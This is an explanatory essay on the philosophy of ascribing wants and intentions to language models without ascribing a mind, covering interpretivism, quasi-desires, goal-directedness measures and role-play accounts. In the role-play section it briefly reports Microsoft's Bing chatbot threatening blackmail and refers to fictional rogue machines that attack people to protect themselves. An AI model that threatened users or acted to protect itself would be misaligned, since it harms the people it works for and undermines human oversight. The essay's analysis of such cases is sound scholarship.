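# Attributing intentions and motivation to learning systems without attributing a mind

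## What is claimed when a program is said to want something

People who build, study or use learning systems often use words for motives to describe them. They say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, or that a chatbot "tries" to please. Many of the same people deny that the system has a mind. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what such descriptions mean and what evidence would justify them. Calling the descriptions anthropomorphism, or the ascribing of human traits to something that is not human, does not settle the disagreement, because ascribing such a trait may be accurate or mistaken.

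The discussion uses one invented example throughout. A user asks a coding assistant to fix a Python function that calls itself endlessly. The assistant is a chatbot that runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. It returns working code and adds a sentence the user did not ask for: "Your Python has stopped swallowing its own tail." The user tells a colleague that the assistant "wanted to make me laugh".

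### Three claims in one remark

At its weakest, the remark that the assistant wants to amuse is a way of predicting what it will do. Someone who supposes that it wants to amuse will expect it to try a different joke if the first falls flat, and to stop joking once it learns that the bug has shut down a hospital's booking system. Someone who supposes only that the assistant scatters puns over its answers will expect neither. If the first person's predictions are better, the talk of wanting is useful, whatever the machinery is like. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits these systems with "quasi-desires" in this modest sense. A system has a quasi-desire when its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring something, whether or not it has real desires.

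The remark may also mean that something inside the system represented the user's amusement and caused the pun. That could be false even if the predictions succeed. The assistant might have reached the tail by association with the snake, since a serpent eating its own tail is a familiar image for a process that feeds on itself, and the user's reaction might have played no part. Conversely, a state aimed at amusement might exist but be overridden by other influences so often that nobody could predict much from it.

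Philosophers make the same distinction about human beings. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, contrasts "deep" theories, which treat beliefs and desires as internal states that represent things and cause behaviour, with "shallow" theories, which treat them as dispositions of the whole system. On a shallow theory, a desire is like a character trait such as conscientiousness. Something in the person's make-up underlies the trait, but the theory does not specify what.

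Finally, the user might mean that the assistant felt something, perhaps an urge to joke or pleasure at the prospect of a laugh, which goes well beyond the other two claims. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate agency (planning, self-control, communication) from experience (pain, pleasure, consciousness). Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress that people who attribute agency to something do not automatically attribute experience to it. They also cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25% for 2034.

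Attributing motivation without attributing a mind involves the first two claims, prediction and internal cause. Feeling is relevant only if someone argues that wanting requires it.

### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. In this sense the word implies neither faith nor doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that believing does not require active reflection. A person can believe all afternoon that there is a mug on the desk while thinking about something else.

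Beliefs and desires explain action only together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. The two states also relate to the world in opposite ways. If there is no beer, Sydney's belief is wrong and she ought to revise it, but her desire is only unsatisfied, and she may go to the shop.

A desire is a state that disposes a system to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this action-based account as the most widely held. Someone who desires tea will typically also enjoy thinking about tea and do so often, but on this account a desire doesn't require either tendency.

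Many philosophers hold that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. They include belief because, if desire were only a disposition to act in ways that produce an outcome, a woman who stutters would desire to stutter, which is absurd. The stricter definition also separates two possible assistants. One makes puns by reflex whenever the vocabulary allows. The other says whatever is likely to amuse this user, given its information, which might be a pun today and an understatement tomorrow. Only the second is a candidate for wanting to make someone laugh, and a user cannot tell from a single pun which assistant produced it.

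Even the stricter version may count too many states as desires. In Dennis Stampe's counterexample, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way. The player does not desire the fault. One reply holds that a desire must have the *function* of producing its outcome, and that spoiling a serve is not part of a nervous belief's function.

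Intending to do something involves a commitment beyond wanting to do it. Someone can want a third slice of cake more than anything else on the table and still not intend to eat it. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which a person fills in later and reasons from in the meantime. For example, a traveller who has decided to fly to Lisbon in May starts asking about hotels and stops considering Oslo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention, and the pun could involve any of them. The assistant might have intended in advance to close with a joke, written the line with the intention of amusing the user, or punned intentionally rather than by accident. An accidental pun is easy to make here, since programmers use "tail call" as a technical term and could put it next to "Python" without meaning to joke.

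Motivation is instrumental when someone does a thing as a means to something else, and intrinsic when they do it for its own sake. A student who practises the piano to pass an examination is instrumentally motivated, while one who plays because she likes playing is intrinsically motivated. Both can be present at once, as when a father wants his daughter to thrive for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire also describes "realizer" desires, in which the thing wanted is an instance of a further end. For someone who wants to be tolerant, holding their tongue at a noisy neighbour is an instance of being tolerant rather than a step towards it. If the assistant wanted anything at all, it might have made the pun to win the user's approval, for the pun's own sake, or as an instance of being friendly.

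"Mind" is the loosest of these terms. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use it for beliefs, desires and intentions, which philosophers call folk psychology. A system that keeps track of where its keys are and plans how to fetch them would have a mind in that sense. Other people reserve the word for beings with an inner life. The narrower term for this is phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to have an experience, such as tasting coffee or stubbing a toe. Someone who says that a model wants things but has no mind contradicts the first usage but may be consistent with the second.

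### Why wanting might not require feeling

Many philosophers hold that a system could have beliefs, desires, intentions and both kinds of motivation without phenomenal consciousness, mainly because of how they define these states. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour results. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, remarks that one such account defines desire by the job it does alongside belief, and not by any particular feeling. Definitions of this kind leave open whether the states feel like anything.

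Everyday examples give some support to the idea that a desire need not be conscious. Someone may want new skates for three months but think of them only a dozen times. Philosophers call a desire "standing" when it is not affecting the person's thought or behavior and "occurrent" when it is. Even an occurrent desire can go unnoticed. A person who wants a new inkstand might become clumsy enough to smash the old one without ever being aware of the wish. Similarly, someone who intends to visit a friend in June still has that intention during dreamless sleep.

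These cases show that a desire can be unconscious at a particular time in a creature that is conscious at other times, but they do not show that something with no experience at all could have desires. Galen Strawson denies that it could, because he thinks any state directed at something requires consciousness, and he ties desire to pleasure and displeasure. Other philosophers say that a standing desire is only a disposition to form a real one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the functional definition, and anyone who rejects that definition can reject the conclusion too.

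### How a language model comes to make a pun

Goldstein and Levinstein describe two main phases in making a chatbot. In the first, developers give the model the opening of an existing text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A fresh model has not yet learned to give "mat" a higher probability than "aardvark" after "The cat sat on the". An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text. It can continue jokes because the training text contains many of them, most written by people who did want to make somebody laugh.

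The system writes an answer by selecting one of the more probable tokens, appending it to the text and running the model again on the result. It therefore produced the line about the tail one token at a time. Nobody can tell from the finished line whether the model had in some sense settled on the joke before it produced the first word.

During each run the model converts every token into a long list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer in the light of earlier tokens. In a conversation about code, for example, the numbers for "Python" come to reflect the programming language rather than the snake. The numbers computed during a run are the model's activations. They are specific to that run, whereas the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further. If the assistant had a standing desire to amuse, its basis would presumably lie in the weights, and an occurrent desire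 would show up in the activations. Researchers can therefore test the claim about an internal cause by examining activations and by steering, which means changing activations during a run to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and further training, often reinforcement learning, makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The "reward" in reinforcement learning is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. The word is misleading, because the model does not collect this number, and in ordinary use there is no reward. If raters liked playful answers, the training will have made puns more likely in friendly exchanges about code. It could have done so by instilling only a habit, or by producing some state directed at the user's amusement or at approval, and the record of rewards is consistent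 with all three.

This training also gives the chatbot a persona, a stable character such as a helpful and mildly witty assistant. The company that deploys the chatbot can adjust the persona with a system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation and that users do not normally see. An instruction there to be informal might be enough to explain the pun. Frankish explains that the chat interface feeds the model the whole conversation so far, up to some limit, with every new message. The conversation does not alter the weights, so anything that carries over from one turn to the next, including any lasting goal, must come from the text the model is fed or from the weights.

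Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the assistant had written there that a joke might lighten the mood. It would then have generated its reply from text that included that sentence, so the sentence could have influenced the reply. But the model generates its chain of thought token by token, just as it does the reply, so the sentence is evidence about where the pun came from and may be wrong.

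The "it" in the user's remark could therefore refer to the network, the chatbot that developers have built on it, or the character on display. Goldstein and Levinstein move freely between the first two, though they take questions about internal representation to be primarily about the network and questions about dispositions to act to be about the chatbot.

### Four readings of the pun

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. According to interpretivism, the view associated with this stance, the user's remark is true if ascribing the want predicts and explains the assistant's behaviour well. On the character view, the want belongs to the witty assistant that the model portrays, not to the model itself. On the statistical view, the jokes in the training text and the ratings that followed are enough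 to explain the pun, and adding "wanted" is an error. On the internal-state view, the remark is true only if the system had a state that played the causal role of a desire and helped produce the pun.

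## The view that successful prediction is enough

Engineers described machines as believing and wanting things long before modern chatbots. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that such descriptions are sometimes correct, if made conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what people know about a machine's state. He considered an ascription legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, a clerk might notice that a booking program "thinks" a customer is flying on Tuesday. If she doesn't know how the program stores dates, she may have no other short way to say what she has found out.

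McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and says it turns on the heating when it believes the room is too cold. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he wanted the theory to include the easy cases. He later compared leaving them out to starting the number system at two. Arithmetic works better with zero and one, even though nobody needs them to count a crowd.

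McCarthy also ascribed mental qualities one at a time. If we list most of the qualities of a human mind and ask whether a machine has all of them, we will conclude that no present machine has a mind and learn nothing further. Asking about each quality separately may show that a program has beliefs but no beliefs about its beliefs. "It wants something but has no mind" can then mean that a machine has one or two mental qualities and lacks the rest. A 1976 draft of McCarthy's paper includes humour among the qualities that seemed much harder to model than love and hate.

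### Three ways to predict the pun

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. This is enough for a stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the curve of a falling stone's path, whereas Newton's laws give the curve directly. From the design stance, an observer assumes that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a chip. From the intentional stance, an observer works out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, and expects the thing to do the same.

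Each strategy applies to the assistant's line about the Python that has stopped swallowing its own tail. An observer who followed the electrical state of every chip could in principle predict the sentence letter by letter, but this would take more work than anyone could do, and the observer would have to start again for the next conversation. An observer taking the design stance notes that raters liked friendly answers and that the system prompt specifies an informal tone, and so expects a light remark after an easy repair. That prediction takes little work and is fairly good. It is less secure than the prediction about the alarm clock, though, because nobody planned the network's weights. Gradient descent set them, and developers often learn what a chatbot does by trying it out. An observer taking the intentional stance supposes that the assistant wants to amuse the user, and that it believes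 the user is relaxed and will understand the reference to a snake.

The last two strategies do about equally well for the sentence already on the screen. They lead to different predictions when a pun fails to amuse, because only an observer who has credited the assistant with a desire to amuse, and not just a habit of punning, expects a different sort of joke next. If that observer keeps predicting better over enough cases, then for an interpretivist the assistant does want to amuse, and there is no further question about whether it *really* does.

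The interpreter still has to decide which desires to ascribe. Frankish treats chatting as a kind of game in which the model makes verbal moves, and he is ready to grant it little more than a desire to play that game and beliefs about which moves suit it. On this reading, the assistant wanted to make a fitting reply and a pun was one, so the interpreter need not ascribe a desire to make the user laugh.

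### Patterns that save information

A sceptic may object that a clever interpreter can read desires into anything. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) answers with a criterion from data compression. A bit map of a picture lists the colour of every dot. The picture contains a pattern if some description of it is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can devise that description.

The website Geometry Matters illustrates the criterion with six images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the one before. Each image takes up 65 KB uncompressed. Compression shrinks the clean board to 1 KB, because a short rule about alternating squares describes nearly all of it. The next four images shrink to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, because the software has to store more exceptions to the rule each time, and the last stays at 65 KB. So a pattern can be present to a greater or lesser degree, and a board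 that is half noise still has one.

Dennett's other illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. A certain group of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal. A computer can run the game cell by cell using rules that contain nothing about gliders. But someone who has noticed the glider can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along, if nothing gets in its way. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same sense as gliders. They are patterns in what people do, and they let us briefly describe behaviour whose full physical description would be unmanageable.

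To apply the test to the assistant, someone could keep a log of whether each of 1,000 conversations ended with a pun, an understatement or no joke. They could then guess each ending from a description of the user and the hypothesis that the assistant wants to amuse. If most of the guesses are right, they can replace the full log with the hypothesis and a list of exceptions. If the list of exceptions is as long as the log, there was no such pattern, even if it felt natural to say that the assistant wanted to amuse.

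### Chalmers's quasi-desires

According to Chalmers, most philosophers do not accept that the right sort of behaviour is sufficient for belief. He therefore keeps the interpretivist's definition but drops the claim that it is a theory of belief or desire. He calls the result "quasi-interpretivism", and it covers both quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The definition stipulates what a new word means, so it cannot be false, but someone can still be wrong about whether a particular system has a particular quasi-desire.

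The new word lets people answer practical questions without debating whether language models can believe anything. A user may need to know whether the coding assistant is treating the machine as Linux or Windows, since the two can require different library calls. "It quasi-believes that this is a Linux machine" answers that question. Quasi-states also combine the way ordinary beliefs and desires do. If the assistant quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, and quasi-believes that a certain repair would help most, then other things being equal it will offer that repair.

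Chalmers himself warns that a system needs very little to have quasi-desires. An observer can interpret a robot vacuum cleaner with a map as believing that the flat has a certain shape and desiring to cross all of it, even if the machine has no mental states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that this leaves people hardly better off than before, because they must eventually find out whether a quasi-desire is an actual desire. He is right that they can't find this out by stipulation, but a user who wonders only whether the assistant will joke again doesn't need to know.

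Dispositionalism, which treats desire as a disposition to act on one's beliefs, is similar to these views but does not involve an interpreter. In practice, the same observations are relevant to both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that some dispositionalists also require a disposition to have certain feelings, which a system without experience would lack. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's influential version has no such requirement.

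### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues make "predicts better" exact by comparing two hypotheses about a system's behaviour. The system either follows a table listing an action for each situation (the device hypothesis) or has a goal and chooses actions that lead to it, with occasional mistakes (the agent hypothesis). The comparison leaves out the design stance.

Each hypothesis covers many possible tables or goals. Orseau and colleagues average over them to find how probable the observed actions were on each hypothesis. They give the two hypotheses equal odds at the start, and Bayes' rule then yields

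P(agent, given the actions) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the actions if the system is an agent, and D the average probability if it is a device. A hypothesis gains by concentrating its bets on what the system in fact did. It loses by having allowed for almost anything.

They tested this on a triangle that moves through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible tables of responses. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. The experimenters moved the triangle along various paths and computed the odds. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight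 to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent hypothesis, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon it could have reached in 36. An agent can evidently be recognised even when it takes an inefficient route, if its destination is hard enough to reach by accident.

In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis fitted this path better when the model required agents to stick to a single goal, but the agent hypothesis fitted much better once the experimenters let agents change goals with a small penalty in probability. The classification of the path therefore depended on what the observer thought agents were like.

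Two of the results deserve some caution. The calculation classified the triangle that followed walls as a device, and Orseau and colleagues remark that one might have been tempted to say that it "wants to avoid walls". But their list of possible goals contained only the four balloons, so they never tested the hypothesis that the triangle was an agent with the goal of avoiding walls. The comparison can also favour one description when both predict poorly. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although both hypotheses predicted its moves slightly worse than random guessing among the four directions would have done.

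How a system works inside does not settle whether it is better treated as an agent or as a device. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that can play at a high level by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Although the network is built like a device, people predict it better by treating it as an agent. Much the same could be true of a language model.

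The range of devices the observer allows also matters. If a device can be any computer program, then some device will contain a planner and a goal and behave exactly as the agent does. The agent hypothesis can then score better than the device hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, set by the length of the code needed to add the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs for running time as well as length, but they note that everything may then start to look like an agent, so agents would need a penalty too. They call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

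### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's choices. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves left or right.

The observer first names a decision (which way the mouse goes), a target (whether it gets the cheese) and a goal, which takes the form of a utility function: plus one for getting the cheese and minus one for missing it. The next step is to work out what a mouse with that goal would do. Only a perfect mouse would go the right way every time, and the measure should not restrict goals to perfect agents. So for every possible rate of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that is as random as it can be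 while still achieving that rate. In the corridor, such a policy goes towards the cheese with some probability *p* and away from it otherwise, whichever side the cheese is on. They pick the value of *p* that best predicts the actual mouse and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. In symbols, for a choice between two options,

score = (average of log *q*) − log ½

where *q* is the probability that the best-fitting policy gave to what the mouse did. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

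For a mouse that reaches the cheese 9 times in 10, the best-fitting policy has *p* = 0.9. Its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469. A coin toss gives −1, so the mouse scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues report 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 8 times in 10 and 0.69 for a perfect one. They use natural logarithms. In bits, their figures are 0.28 and 1, which agree with the calculation above.

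Bits also measure the size of Dennett's compressed pictures. Recording the direction of 1,000 runs takes 1,000 bits if the observer doesn't know the mouse's goal. An observer who knows where the cheese was each time, and that this mouse gets it nine times in ten, needs only about 469 bits.

Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1, because its record is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative in such cases. An outcome that the decision cannot affect always scores zero, and easy goals score lower than hard ones. In a grid world with a cliff along one edge, the researchers enlarged the goal region in steps from one square to four. The score of the best policy for that goal fell each time, because more ways of moving would have succeeded anyway. Similarly, laughter is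 poor evidence that anyone was trying to cause it if the user laughs at nearly everything.

The corridor example can be adapted to puns. Suppose that half of all users enjoy puns, the other half enjoy only understatement, and the conversation shows which kind a user is. An assistant that picks the fitting style 9 times in 10 scores 0.531 bits for the goal of amusing people. An assistant that puns at everybody scores 0, although its behavior is entirely predictable. It amuses half its users, as it would if it chose a style at random, so the hypothesis that it aims to amuse doesn't help an observer predict its choices. The score thus measures a difference between the two assistants from the discussion of desire, one that puns by reflex and one that suits the joke to the person.

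That score depends on where the observer looks for the goal. If the target is the assistant's own text, any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score, because some utility function ranks exactly those outputs highest. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very insightful. The target has to be something the text affects, such as the user's reaction. Researchers also need to try different policies in the environment, so old transcripts are not enough.

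*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The observer does choose the decision, the target and the range of goals, but once those are fixed, everyone who does the calculation gets the same saving of 0.531 bits for the 9-in-10 mouse. This looks like the kind of objectivity that Dennett claimed for patterns, and a critic who wants a measure free of the observer's choices will object to his patterns too.

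### Thermostats, thermometers and ELIZA

The most common complaint against this approach is that it attributes beliefs and desires too freely. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, calls McCarthy's account of the thermostat his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer, and mockingly recounts the three beliefs that McCarthy gave it. The argument behind the complaint is that if a thermostat wants the room to be warm, and a thermometer wants to show the right temperature, then learning that a chatbot wants something tells us very little about it.

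Interpretivists usually reply that an ascription is warranted only where no simpler stance explains the behaviour as well. This rules out the thermometer, because mercury expands when it warms up, and the supposed wish to be accurate adds no prediction to that. The thermostat is harder to rule out. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The score from the mouse example does not exclude the thermostat, because the score compares the goal only with chance. A thermostat that faces cold and warm rooms equally often, and always switches the right way, scores the full bit, just as a perfect mouse does. Anyone who relies on the interpretivist reply also needs to compare the goal with rival explanations, as Orseau and colleagues do.

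The reply also fits awkwardly with Dennett's criterion for real patterns, which requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, not that it be the shortest available. If interpretivists keep this looser test, the thermostat has a desire, though a very thin one. If they insist that no simpler stance will do, the thermostat has no desire, but whether a system wants anything then depends on what rival descriptions are available. Suppose engineers published a one-page mechanical rule that predicted every joke the assistant makes. The stricter test would imply that the assistant had never wanted to amuse anyone, while the looser test would preserve its desire alongside a better explanation. The stricter test is closer to how people ordinarily talk, since they stop saying "it wants to" once they know the mechanism.

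Congdon illustrates the complaint with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords in the user's message and turned them into questions. An interpreter could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the user, but to Congdon the difference between ELIZA and a modern chatbot seems to be one of kind, not degree. The stricter test can explain part of that impression. A short list of rewriting rules predicts what ELIZA will do, including its mistakes. If you mention your mother, it may ask to hear more about your family, however much you have already told it. Someone curious about your family would not do that. Nobody has such a short list of rules for a modern language model. Any remaining difference in kind would have to lie in something other than predictability.

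### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by consulting a list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length, which its programmers wrote in advance. Whatever the user types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. By lookup alone, it could make the pun about the tail and follow it with an understatement when the pun fell flat. Block thought the machine plainly had no intelligence of its own, even though its behaviour would support the same predictions as a witty person's.

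A committed interpretivist can accept that the machine wants to amuse. "It wants to amuse" is a far shorter description than the list, so the agent hypothesis would be far better by the reasoning applied to AlphaGo's network. Many people will take that conclusion as a reason to reject interpretivism.

Another reply is that a machine that looks up all its responses would be too large to exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only a tiny share of them make sense, but a conversation contains many messages, and the possibilities multiply with each one. Anything small enough to exist that behaves as well must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking things up. This is sound as a practical point, but it changes the theory. Interpretivism treated good behaviour as sufficient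 in itself, whereas this reply treats it as *evidence* for suitable machinery inside, so anyone who finds it persuasive has begun to care about what happens inside the system.

### Desires that change with the prompt

Language models raise a difficulty that thermostats do not, because a change of context easily changes what they seem to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a definition of belief in Dennett's spirit but finds it significantly harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. Models also readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. Congdon gives the example of a user who tells a model to act as a villain, which immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs. He concludes that talk of quasi-beliefs has limited use here and prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". For Goldstein and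 Levinstein, too, much depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for a system to have quasi-desires. Where its behaviour is too erratic to interpret, the system lacks the relevant quasi-desires but may still have many others. On his account, an assistant could have a quasi-desire to produce working code in nearly every conversation but no settled quasi-desire about jokes.

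Interpreters can also include the prompt in the desire they attribute to a system. MacDermott and colleagues note that some agents take an instruction as part of their input, and that an observer will see how goal-directed these agents are only by including the instruction in the target. For example, an assistant that is kind or villainous as instructed seems consistent to someone who supposes that it wants to do as it is told, but incoherent to someone trying to decide whether it wants to be kind.

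This defence may require the user to give up the original claim that the assistant wanted to make anyone laugh. Suppose the assistant jokes when the prompt asks for informality and stops when it asks for formality, whoever the user is and however the jokes are received. A desire to follow the prompt then predicts everything that a desire to amuse would predict, and more. By the interpretivist's own standard, the user should then say that the assistant wanted to do as the prompt asked. But if the assistant kept adjusting its jokes to what each user found funny under the same prompt, a desire to amuse would predict adjustments that the prompt alone would not.

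## The view that the wants belong to a character

A chatbot can turn from helper to villain when a user tells it to, which makes it hard to attribute a single set of desires to the language model. This is less of a problem for those who think the desires belong to the characters the model produces. Similarly, a novelist can write a saint and a poisoner in the same chapter without readers concluding that the novelist's own wishes are incoherent.

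### Role play without a fixed part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from a model that has been through only the first phase of training, text prediction. Developers can turn it into a chatbot by preceding the conversation with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges. The model then produces the most plausible continuation, which is whatever someone fitting the description would say next. It will therefore give helpful answers even if nothing in it favours helping anyone.

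The script describes the character only briefly, so the conversation soon adds to that description and may override it. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened blackmail and professed love. Shanahan and colleagues point to stock characters in the training text, such as the rejected lover and the rogue machine that attacks people to protect itself. When a conversation begins to resemble a story about one of these characters, the model becomes more likely to produce the story's next line.

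Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an actor in improvised theatre, because the text so far always fits many characters and the model keeps all of them open to some degree. They find this comparison closer than one to an actor playing Hamlet, who knows his character before the play starts. They call the characters "simulacra" and the model, together with the procedure that picks each token, the "simulator".

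Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how a conversation narrows the range. Suppose that two characters are equally likely at the start, a joker who puns in half of his replies and a technician who puns in one reply out of fifty. After one pun,

P(joker, given the pun) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.96

and the chance of a pun in the next reply has risen from 26% to 48%. The assistant may therefore joke again partly because it joked once, even if the first joke was a fluke. This describes the model's output only. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters explicitly.

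### The guessing game

Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who has chosen a teapot answers every question by thinking about the teapot. On their account, a chatbot that has agreed to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object, and when the user gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the user then has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

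So the chatbot had not committed to any object, and hence had no intention about one, whatever it told the user. It may still have had other intentions, since something kept each new answer consistent with the rules of the game and the earlier replies. The test is better at showing that a chatbot has not chosen an object than at showing that it has. If a chatbot names a teapot every time, it may have chosen the teapot in advance, or its answers may have left no other likely candidate.

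Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that the lack of commitment is easy to fix. A chatbot can write "teapot" in a hidden note before the first question, and this will constrain its answers as long as the note stays in the text the model receives. Many recent models could do this in their chain of thought. Whether a chatbot has settled on something therefore depends on the system and the conversation.

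The user could test the pun the same way, by going back to the end of the repair and generating the closing remark twenty more times. If eighteen of the remarks are jokes but only two mention a tail, the assistant had a steady tendency to joke but hadn't planned that particular joke. If only one is a joke, the original was probably luck.

Shanahan and colleagues also claim that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals at all. In their view, a user who coaxes abusive language out of a chatbot has found another character rather than the actor behind it, because it is "role-play all the way down". The guessing game does not support a claim that broad. It shows that a chatbot can lack one commitment it appears to have, but the network could still have other goals. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote mainly about models that had been through only the first phase of training, and they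 warn that reinforcement learning may break down the distinction between simulator and character.

### Make-believe that tells people something

If the assistant is a character, "it wanted to make me laugh" may be true only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches a position of this kind from a puzzle about language. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" learns something, yet most philosophical theories of meaning seem to imply that the answer is literally meaningless. These theories require a speaker who has intentions, follows conventions or stands in the right causal relations to things in the world, and chatbots appear not to meet these requirements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, have since argued that the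 output is indeed meaningless because the models lack the right intentions.

Mallory's solution draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children pretend that the carpet is lava, the carpet is a prop, and its edges determine where they must imagine the lava. An object can be a prop even if nobody intended it to be one when it was made or grown, as when an actor stabs Caesar with a banana. People also use make-believe to learn about the prop itself. A teacher who says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot asks the class to imagine Italy as a boot so that they can find the town.

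On this account, a user imagines that somebody is answering and picks up real information in the process. The user can rely on that information when the prop is reliable. A pocket calculator does not know what its numerals mean, but its display matches the results of correct arithmetic. A Ouija board supports the same kind of game, but nothing connects its letters to the facts.

Mallory uses the theory to defend a woman whom many books on AI treat as a dupe. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to DOCTOR, its therapist role, and he took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory points out that if she had really believed DOCTOR was real, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. In Mallory's view, she was more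 likely like a theatregoer who cries at a death on stage and would rather a colleague did not watch. Mallory accepts that some other users really are deceived.

Treated the same way, the remark about the pun is literally false but true within the game. It is still useful, because the colleague who hears it learns that the software is likely to joke.

### Characters with minds of their own

Keeling and Street (2026) think it plausible that the character literally has the want. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, they apply Dennett's test for real patterns to the conversation and conclude that, if interpretivism is correct, there is a good case that characters have beliefs, desires and intentions. They do not claim that characters are conscious.

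Keeling and Street first have to explain why this reasoning does not imply that every character in every game has a mind. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as the Ruthless Queen and he as Cadenza the Bard. Callum predicts the Queen's moves from her wish to keep order at court, which is far easier than predicting them from Roberta's neurons. But Roberta's own wish to keep the game going and her idea of the Queen predict the same moves. They also predict what Roberta will do when the players break off to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the Queen has no mind of her own, because the two players' minds explain everything that adding minds for the two characters would.

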